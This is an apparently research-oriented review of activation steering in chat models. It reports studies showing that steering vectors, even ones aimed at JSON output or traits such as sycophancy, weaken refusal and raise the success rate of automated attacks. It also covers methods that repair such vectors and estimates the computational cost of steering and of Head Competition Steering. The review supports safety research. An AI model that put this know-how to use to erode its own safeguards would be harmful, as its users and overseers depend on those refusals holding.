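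Part of the contrast between direct and adversarial requests may be a ceiling effect. When a model is almost certain to refuse, a moderate push toward answering changes few outcomes, but the same push changes many more when refusing and answering are about equally likely. Odds make the two cases easier to compare. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering cut the odds of a safe reply from about 32 to 13 for direct requests, a factor of 2.4, and from 1.2 to 0.37 under adversarial prompting, a factor of 3.3. By this measure, steering weakened refusal of direct requests almost as much as refusal under adversarial prompting, even though the percentage of safe replies fell much less.

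Gemma refused direct requests slightly more reliably but became less resistant to adversarial prompts, which the ceiling effect doesn't explain. In Qwen, the odds of a safe reply fell by a factor of only 1.2 on direct requests, compared with 1.9 on adversarial ones. Testing these two models only on direct requests would have missed a real difference.

Goyal and Daumé looked for a cause in the activations. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, adversarial harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. Requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless need a smaller push to cross it. Goyal and Daumé conclude that a vector that encourages answers to harmless prompts also encourages answers to these disguised ones.

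This account may also explain why including refusals in the training data didn't help. The examples were direct harmful requests, which lie far from the boundary. Results were much the same without these examples, and the method in the table caused the same 28-point loss in Llama-3.1-8B.

The problem also appeared outside refusal, in a second experiment that steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35% to 52–57%, and without a text the model answered about as well as before. But when the text was irrelevant, accuracy fell from 46% to 21–25%, because steering had made the model rely more on any text, useful or not.

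### Steering for other purposes

A developer might steer a model for reasons unrelated to refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such cases on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One steering vector made the models more likely to answer ordinary requests, and the other made them reply in JSON, a structured data format.

Both vectors worked as intended. The first reduced refusals of 100 harmless instructions from 9 to 6 in Llama-2, from 2 to 0 in Llama-3 and from 18 to 1 in Gemma. The second raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the steered models were also less safe, and the success rate of automated attacks rose above 80%, in some cases to nearly 99%. In the two Llama models, the first vector therefore prevented only two or three unnecessary refusals of the 100 instructions, while making the models much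 less safe.

The JSON result is more surprising, because the vector doesn't target refusal. Xiong and colleagues argue that both vectors make the model less likely to open its reply with a refusal. A JSON reply normally starts with a bracket, not with "I cannot", and much of a chat model's safety training acts through the first few words of the reply.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues carried out a broader audit in March 2026, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy and openness. Some vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by up to 50. Without adversarial prompting, most changes were below 15 points.

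The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect on safety, but its geometry was a good one. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to predict how fast the ASR rises with steering strength:

ASR slope = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r)

In five of the six models, trait steering vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened safety, and those that pointed toward it strengthened safety, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, was the exception, with a correlation of 0.15. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, but a coincidence is unlikely because the pattern appeared in five models.

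A steering vector's alignment with refusal also affected responses to harmless requests. The vector for a form of self-awareness pointed away from refusal and reduced false refusals, while a vector that pointed toward refusal increased them sharply.

The audit also reports that γ₁ grew in magnitude with model size, from −37 in Llama-2-7B to −193 in Qwen2.5-32B, and concludes that larger models are more sensitive. This comparison also requires matched steering strength, but the researchers used the same multipliers for every model, and the same multiplier gives a stronger push when the vector is longer. A later study used smaller multipliers for Qwen2.5-14B than for two smaller models during training, because the Qwen model's activations were larger at the steered layer. Part of the apparent effect of model size may therefore come from stronger steering.

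### Repairing a steering vector

If the overlap with refusal causes the damage, removing the overlap should repair the vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along r before adding the vector to the model:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Here r has length 1. The average absolute change in ASR shrank by about 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. In one test of Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore part of the cause, but most of the effect remained.

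This reduction is small given how well overlap with r predicted the safety effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, so a vector that no longer points along r can still affect the others. They also suggest that later layers may recreate part of what the researchers removed. The first explanation fits the strong correlation if vectors that overlap with r usually overlap with the other safety directions too.

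*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) presents a more successful repair. The method, CAST, shares its name with Lee and colleagues' gated method but has a different purpose. It applies the same subtraction to the steering vector, but learns which direction to remove instead of using the known refusal direction.

The search minimizes a safety loss under two conditions:

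minimize L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε and L_false refusal ≤ 0

The safety loss compares steered and unsteered probabilities for refusal words such as "I" and "cannot" on harmful prompts. The first condition keeps the vector's intended effect close to the original, and the second prevents the probability of refusal from rising on harmless prompts. Each condition has a weight λ, which the program updates after every step:

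λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − ε))

If the search violates a condition, that condition's weight rises until the search corrects the violation. The weight falls when the condition is met by a comfortable margin, so safety has more influence on the search.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits on direct harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they had left out of training. These are the average ASRs:

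| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction again undid only part of the rise caused by steering: 13% in Qwen2.5-7B, 15% in Llama and 45% in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction undid 93% of the rise in Llama and more than all of it in both Qwen models. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models.

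The number of directions removed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Removing one can be enough if the search finds the right one for the given steering vector, even though refusal as a whole may involve several. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, removing two learned directions lowered the attack success rate by a further 1.9 points but cut the vector's intended effect by more than half, and removing four or eight was no safer than removing one.

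Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of the vector that harms safety is largely separable from the useful part. The results support this in practice, but subtracting a learned direction can also add a component that the original vector lacked. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the intended effect and the second represents refusal, and the original vector is (1, 0). Removing its part along the direction (0.5, −0.87) gives (0.75, 0.43), which keeps three quarters of the intended effect but also pushes toward refusal.

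A new push toward refusal could explain part of why the repaired Qwen models were safer than the unsteered ones. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) fell below the unsteered level whether the steering was applied forward or in reverse. If the push were the only cause, reversing the steering would have reversed it and made the model less safe. Adding only the subtracted part to an unsteered model would show how much of the safety gain comes from this push.

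Both conditions are necessary. In a test with one vector in Llama, the full method left the attack success rate (ASR) 1.6 points above the unsteered level and false refusals 1.8 points below it. Without the limit on false refusals, the ASR was only 0.2 points above the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 13.2 points. With neither condition, false refusals rose by 50.4 points, and the intended effect reversed because the model refused most questions.

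In Llama, repairing the vectors by removing the direction that weakened safety also removed nearly all of their benefit on over-refusal. The original vectors for power-seeking and self-awareness had reduced over-refusal on XSTest by 2.4 and 4.4 points, but after the repair it was within 0.2 points of the unsteered level in both cases. This loss matters little for a vector with another purpose, but it could cancel the intended effect of the over-refusal vectors that Goyal and Daumé tested.

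## What steering costs in computation

Deng and colleagues write that distilling Head Competition Steering (HCS) into a student improves safety "without additional computational overhead". Overhead can mean several different costs, and a method can leave one of them unchanged while raising another:

- Arithmetic is the number of additions and multiplications for each token.
- Time to first token is how long the user waits while the model processes the prompt.
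- Time per token determines how fast the reply then appears.
- Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second for all its users together.
- Memory holds the weights, the KV cache and anything the method adds.
- One-off work includes finding the components, fitting vectors or gates, and training a student.

### The arithmetic for a 7-billion-weight model

A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 additions, or 0.00003% of that. Adding a vector at all 32 layers takes 131,072 additions, or about 0.001%. Scaling an attention head in LLaMA-2-7B takes only 128 multiplications, because the head produces 128 numbers before the layer's output matrix converts them into a vector of 4,096.

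Papers often say that steering adds little computation, and these figures show why. Wu (2025), in the blog post *On representation steering*, objects that such papers tend not to calculate how much it adds, and that a steering prompt adds very little too. Wu estimates that a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the arithmetic once the context reaches a few thousand tokens.

That estimate assumes much smaller keys and values than LLaMA-2-7B has. In LLaMA-2-7B, each token already in the context requires about 0.5 million operations every time the model writes a new one (4 × 4,096 × 32). A 400-token safety prompt would therefore add about 210 million operations per generated token, or 1.5%. This is about 50,000 times as many operations as adding a vector at one layer, but it is still a small increase. Saving computation is thus a weak reason to choose steering over a safety prompt. Wu points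 out that steering takes extra work to integrate into the software, so it has to produce better behavior to justify that work.

### Measured speeds

Xu and colleagues timed their steering software, EasySteer, on an A6000 GPU with a 28-layer model of 1.5 billion weights. They used steering vectors made entirely of zeros, so the replies kept the same length and the timings reflect only the work of steering. Speeds are in tokens per second:

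| Steering | Time to first token | Single request, up to 128 tokens | Single request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 ms | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 47.1 ms | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 51.0 ms | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 53.5 ms | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

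Steering all the layers slowed a single short reply by 21%, but it reduced throughput by only 6.5% when the server generated many long replies at once. A busy server can spread the fixed part of the overhead over all its requests.

The short single replies show how large this fixed part is. Without steering, the model took an average of 14.8 ms per token. Steering one layer added 1.7 ms, and steering the other 27 added another 2.3 ms in total, or less than 0.1 ms each. Every layer needs the same number of additions, so the arithmetic can't explain why the first steered layer added about 20 times as much time as each of the others. Most of the 1.7 ms probably came from having the steering software switched on.

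Xu and colleagues also found that, for batches of long replies, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as one older steering program and 22.3 times as fast as another, with all three steering every layer. EasySteer runs on vLLM, which is built for serving many requests efficiently, while the older programs run on a general-purpose library, so much of the gap may come from the underlying software. The comparison doesn't include unsteered speeds for that library, so it doesn't measure how much steering itself slowed the older programs.

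The zero vectors make the comparison fair, but they leave out the effect of steering on response length. A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer, so a model steered toward refusal may need less computation per request even though each token takes longer. If the request was harmless, the shorter response doesn't help the user, who may have to ask again.

### Why software can outweigh arithmetic

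A forward pass consists of many operations on the GPU, and the software has to start each one separately. When the model writes one token at a time for one user, starting the operations can take longer than the calculations. A steering step that does almost no arithmetic still adds operations that the software must start, and it may prevent the software from using shortcuts that assume an unmodified model.

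Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues timed two unmodified Qwen2.5 models on an A100 GPU. The model with 1.5 billion weights generated 26.9 tokens per second, and the one with 7 billion generated 26.2. If arithmetic or reading the weights from memory had been the bottleneck, the larger model should have been several times slower, so software was probably the main limit for both.

The same researchers timed their gate, which estimates at every token and layer how strongly to steer. For the 7-billion-weight model, the gate took about 58 microseconds per layer, on top of the time for adding a constant vector. The gate needs only about 7,000 operations, while an A100 at its peak rate could do roughly all the arithmetic of a forward pass in 58 microseconds.

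### Timings of gated and fine-grained methods

Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer, their learned-boundary method, with SaP, an earlier method that uses gradient descent to find each correction as the model generates text.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AUSteer, which scales at most 100 individual activation values instead of whole attention heads or layers. They tested it on reasoning, mathematics, toxicity and general helpfulness, but not on refusal. They also timed two older methods that steer selected attention heads. ITI adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, and SADI scales the outputs.

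| Method | Model and GPU | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Qwen2.5-7B, A100 | Tokens per second, single request | 26.2 | 25.6 | 2% |
| The same with a gate | Qwen2.5-7B, A100 | Tokens per second, single request | 26.2 | 24.6 | 7% |
| BarrierSteer | Qwen2-1.5B, H200 | Time for one set of replies | 35.3 s | 39.4 s | 12% |
| SaP | Qwen2-1.5B, H200 | Time for one set of replies | 35.3 s | 102.1 s | 189% |
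| AUSteer | Gemma-2-9B, H100 | Time for seven test sets | 53 min 12 s | 54 min 41 s | 3% |
| SADI | Gemma-2-9B, H100 | Time for seven test sets | 53 min 12 s | 55 min 5 s | 4% |
| ITI | Gemma-2-9B, H100 | Time for seven test sets | 53 min 12 s | 59 min 29 s | 12% |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods across studies, because the models, GPUs and software differ. Total times also depend on the length of the replies, which steering can change. But most of the methods add 2% to 12% computing overhead, so a gate that reads the model's activations is practical.

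The gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues increased the time to first token by 8.5% for a single 256-token prompt, but by only 0.2% for a 1,024-token one. Several of their measured overheads are slightly negative. Extra work can't make a model faster, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise.

Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer takes 2.40 ms for each token it steers, compared with 191 ms for SaP, and they describe their method as up to 79 times faster. Over the whole set of replies, BarrierSteer added 4.2 seconds and SaP added 66.8, about 16 times as much. Cutting SaP's search from 100 steps to one only reduced its delay per token from 191 ms to 140 ms, so most of the delay doesn't come from repeating the search, and a more efficient version of SaP might be much faster.

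The size of the gate had only a modest effect on its speed. When Tran and colleagues enlarged BarrierSteer's boundary networks about 30-fold, from 0.8 million to 23.6 million weights, the time per steered token less than doubled, from 1.28 ms to 2.40 ms.

AUSteer, SADI and ITI each used 18 GB of GPU memory, the same as the unmodified model. Feng and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to choose the numbers that AUSteer scales. In their test on a compressed Llama model with 70 billion weights, AUSteer increased the time for one test set from 226 to 234 seconds, or by 3.5%. This is one of the few timings for a large model, and the relative slowdown was similar to that for the smaller model.

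### Building steering into the weights

Some forms of steering need no extra step while the model runs, because a developer can make the same change once in the weights. Feng and colleagues write the product of a weight matrix W and an input x as a sum over the matrix's columns:

Wx = Σ xᵢWᵢ

Here xᵢ is one number in the input and Wᵢ is the column it multiplies. If steering always multiplies xᵢ by the same factor w, then

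(w · xᵢ)Wᵢ = xᵢ(w · Wᵢ)

Scaling the column once therefore has the same effect as scaling the input at every token. An attention head in LLaMA-2-7B supplies 128 of the inputs to its layer's output matrix, so amplifying the head means multiplying 128 columns by w. Amplifying three heads would change about 1.6 million of the model's nearly 7 billion weights. The edited model would run at the same speed as the original.

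In LLaMA, amplifying three safety heads in a single run achieved much of the improvement that HCS did. A developer could do this without adding computation during generation or training a student model. The effect of this amplification on general ability and ordinary requests is still unknown.

A constant added vector can go into a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output:

Wx + b + λr = Wx + (b + λr)

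LLaMA models don't have a bias at this point in the network, so a developer would have to add one and use software that supports it. The model still performs the 4,096 additions, but as part of an ordinary layer. The method only works if the steering applies with the same strength at every token position. If a program steers only the reply, or changes the strength during it, adding the vector has to remain a separate step.

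LoRA updates can also be merged into the model's weights, because they are already changes to a weight matrix. Once a developer computes W + (s/r) · BA and stores the result, the model has the same size and speed as before. Keeping B and A separate adds a little arithmetic but lets the operator switch the update on for some requests and off for others, which restores some of the control lost in distillation.

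In the timings by Feng and colleagues, AUSteer multiplies each selected number by a factor fixed in advance, and ITI adds fixed vectors. Developers could build both operations into the model's weights, so the 3% and 12% overheads in the table come from how the researchers ran the methods and are avoidable.

A gate steers some inputs and not others, which one fixed set of weights can't do, so the program has to calculate the gate's value as it runs. AlphaSteer also computes its vector during the run, by multiplying the current activation by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This takes about 34 million operations for each steered layer, or 0.24% of a forward pass.

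A developer can't build HCS into the weights either. HCS combines three sets of logits, each of which depends nonlinearly on the amplified heads, so in general no simple edit to one network will give the same result. A developer can only approximate it through distillation.

### What Head Competition Steering costs

HCS runs the network three times for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 42 billion operations instead of 14 billion. Amplifying heads also changes the activations in later layers, including the cached keys and values, so each run needs its own cache.

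LLaMA-2-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in all 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

or about 0.5 MB per token. Three caches take about 1.6 MB. For a context of 2,048 tokens, the total rises from 1.1 GB to 3.2 GB. The weights take about 14 GB, but the three runs can share a single copy.

A 48 GB A6000 GPU would have about 34 GB left for caches. Before allowing for working memory, this is enough for 31 requests of 2,048 tokens with the ordinary model, but only 10 with HCS. A server short of memory would therefore handle about a third as many requests at once using HCS.

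An efficient program could avoid some of this computation, because all three runs process the same tokens and are identical up to the first layer with an amplified head. If 13 of the 32 layers came before that point, the program could compute those 13 once and the other 19 three times. The arithmetic would then be (13 + 3 × 19) / 32, or about 2.2 times that of the ordinary model, and the cache would shrink by a similar proportion. Deng and colleagues don't describe any such sharing.

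The delay can also be much less than threefold, because a GPU can process the three runs as a batch. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues timed a 7-billion-weight model without steering. It wrote 26.2 tokens per second for one request and 106.1 in total for four requests together. Each step took about 38 ms in both cases, so the three extra sequences added no delay. On similar hardware that isn't otherwise busy, a single HCS user might hardly notice a slowdown.

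When the prompt is long, HCS would probably make the user wait nearly three times as long for the first token, because a long prompt already keeps the GPU busy. Processing one prompt of 1,024 tokens took 83 ms, while processing four took 318 ms, or 3.8 times as long. With prompts of 256 tokens, four took only 2.2 times as long as one.

Each HCS request takes up three places in a batch that could otherwise serve three users. When the server has enough requests to fill its batches, throughput could fall to about a third of its normal level. These estimates come from a different model running without HCS, so someone would have to time HCS itself to confirm them.

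### Does the student really add no overhead?

Deng and colleagues report no timings, but their claim about the computing resources needed to run the student is well founded. The student uses one forward pass and one cache. If a developer merges the LoRA update into the weights, the student does the same arithmetic and uses the same amount of memory as the original model. Measurements would be necessary only if the update stayed separate.

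However, the claim leaves out the one-off work. A developer has to find the heads, test what they do, choose α and generate the teacher's replies before training a student. Deng and colleagues report using four A6000 GPUs but do not say for how long.

By a rough estimate, the search for heads is the largest part. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and path patching needs at least one run per head for each of the 100 samples, or 102,400 runs. If prompts average 50 tokens, that is about 5.1 million tokens. The A100 in the timings above processed batches of prompts at about 13,500 tokens per second with a model of similar size. At that rate, the search would take a little over six minutes. Inefficient research code could easily take ten times as long, but even an hour on one GPU is a small expense for anyone serving a model to the public.

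The omitted computation is therefore modest. Staff time may matter more, because someone has to repeat the search, the tuning and the safety tests for each new model. The estimate applies only to a model of this size, because a larger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer.

### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation makes sense as a way to save computation once its one-off cost is less than what it saves. Let F be the cost of producing the student, c_steered the cost of processing one token with steering, and c_student the cost with the student. The break-even point in tokens served is

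N = F / (c_steered − c_student)

For HCS, the simplest unit of computation is one token passing once through the network. Then c_steered is 3 and c_student is 1, so the student saves 2 units on every token served. The search for heads doesn't belong in F, because running HCS directly requires it too.

Suppose again that prompts have 50 tokens, and that all 520 training replies reach the limit of 32 tokens. Generating the replies with HCS takes about 128,000 units (520 × 82 × 3). Training passes over the data five times, and a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, which adds about 640,000 units. F is then about 770,000, and N is about 385,000 tokens. If each request has 400 tokens, counting prompt and reply, the student saves as much computation as it took to create after fewer than 1,000 requests.

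The break-even point depends on how busy the server is. It comes later if the GPU has unused capacity, because the extra HCS runs then add little beyond electricity use and a slower first token. But even if the saving per token were a tenth as large, the break-even point would come at about 3.9 million tokens, which a popular service could process within hours.

SafeSteer-D's teacher adds one constant vector, so the denominator is close to zero and N is very large. A developer who only wanted to save computation could add the vector to a bias term without any training.

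Both students always use more total computation than the unmodified model, which takes the same computation to run but needs no preparation. F is part of the computation needed for the added safety.

### Use in deployed models

All of these timings come from research experiments. Xu and colleagues describe EasySteer as making steering ready for production, but this doesn't show that anyone uses it in a public product. Tran and colleagues cite classifiers that read a model's activations in what they call "production-grade settings". These classifiers aren't examples of steering, because they detect unsafe text without changing the activations.

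We therefore don't know whether any developer steers a public model for safety. Finding out would require searching developers' technical documents, which the timing studies don't include. Outside testing would help little if the developer had built the steering into the weights, because the model would run at its normal speed and the change would look like the result of ordinary training.
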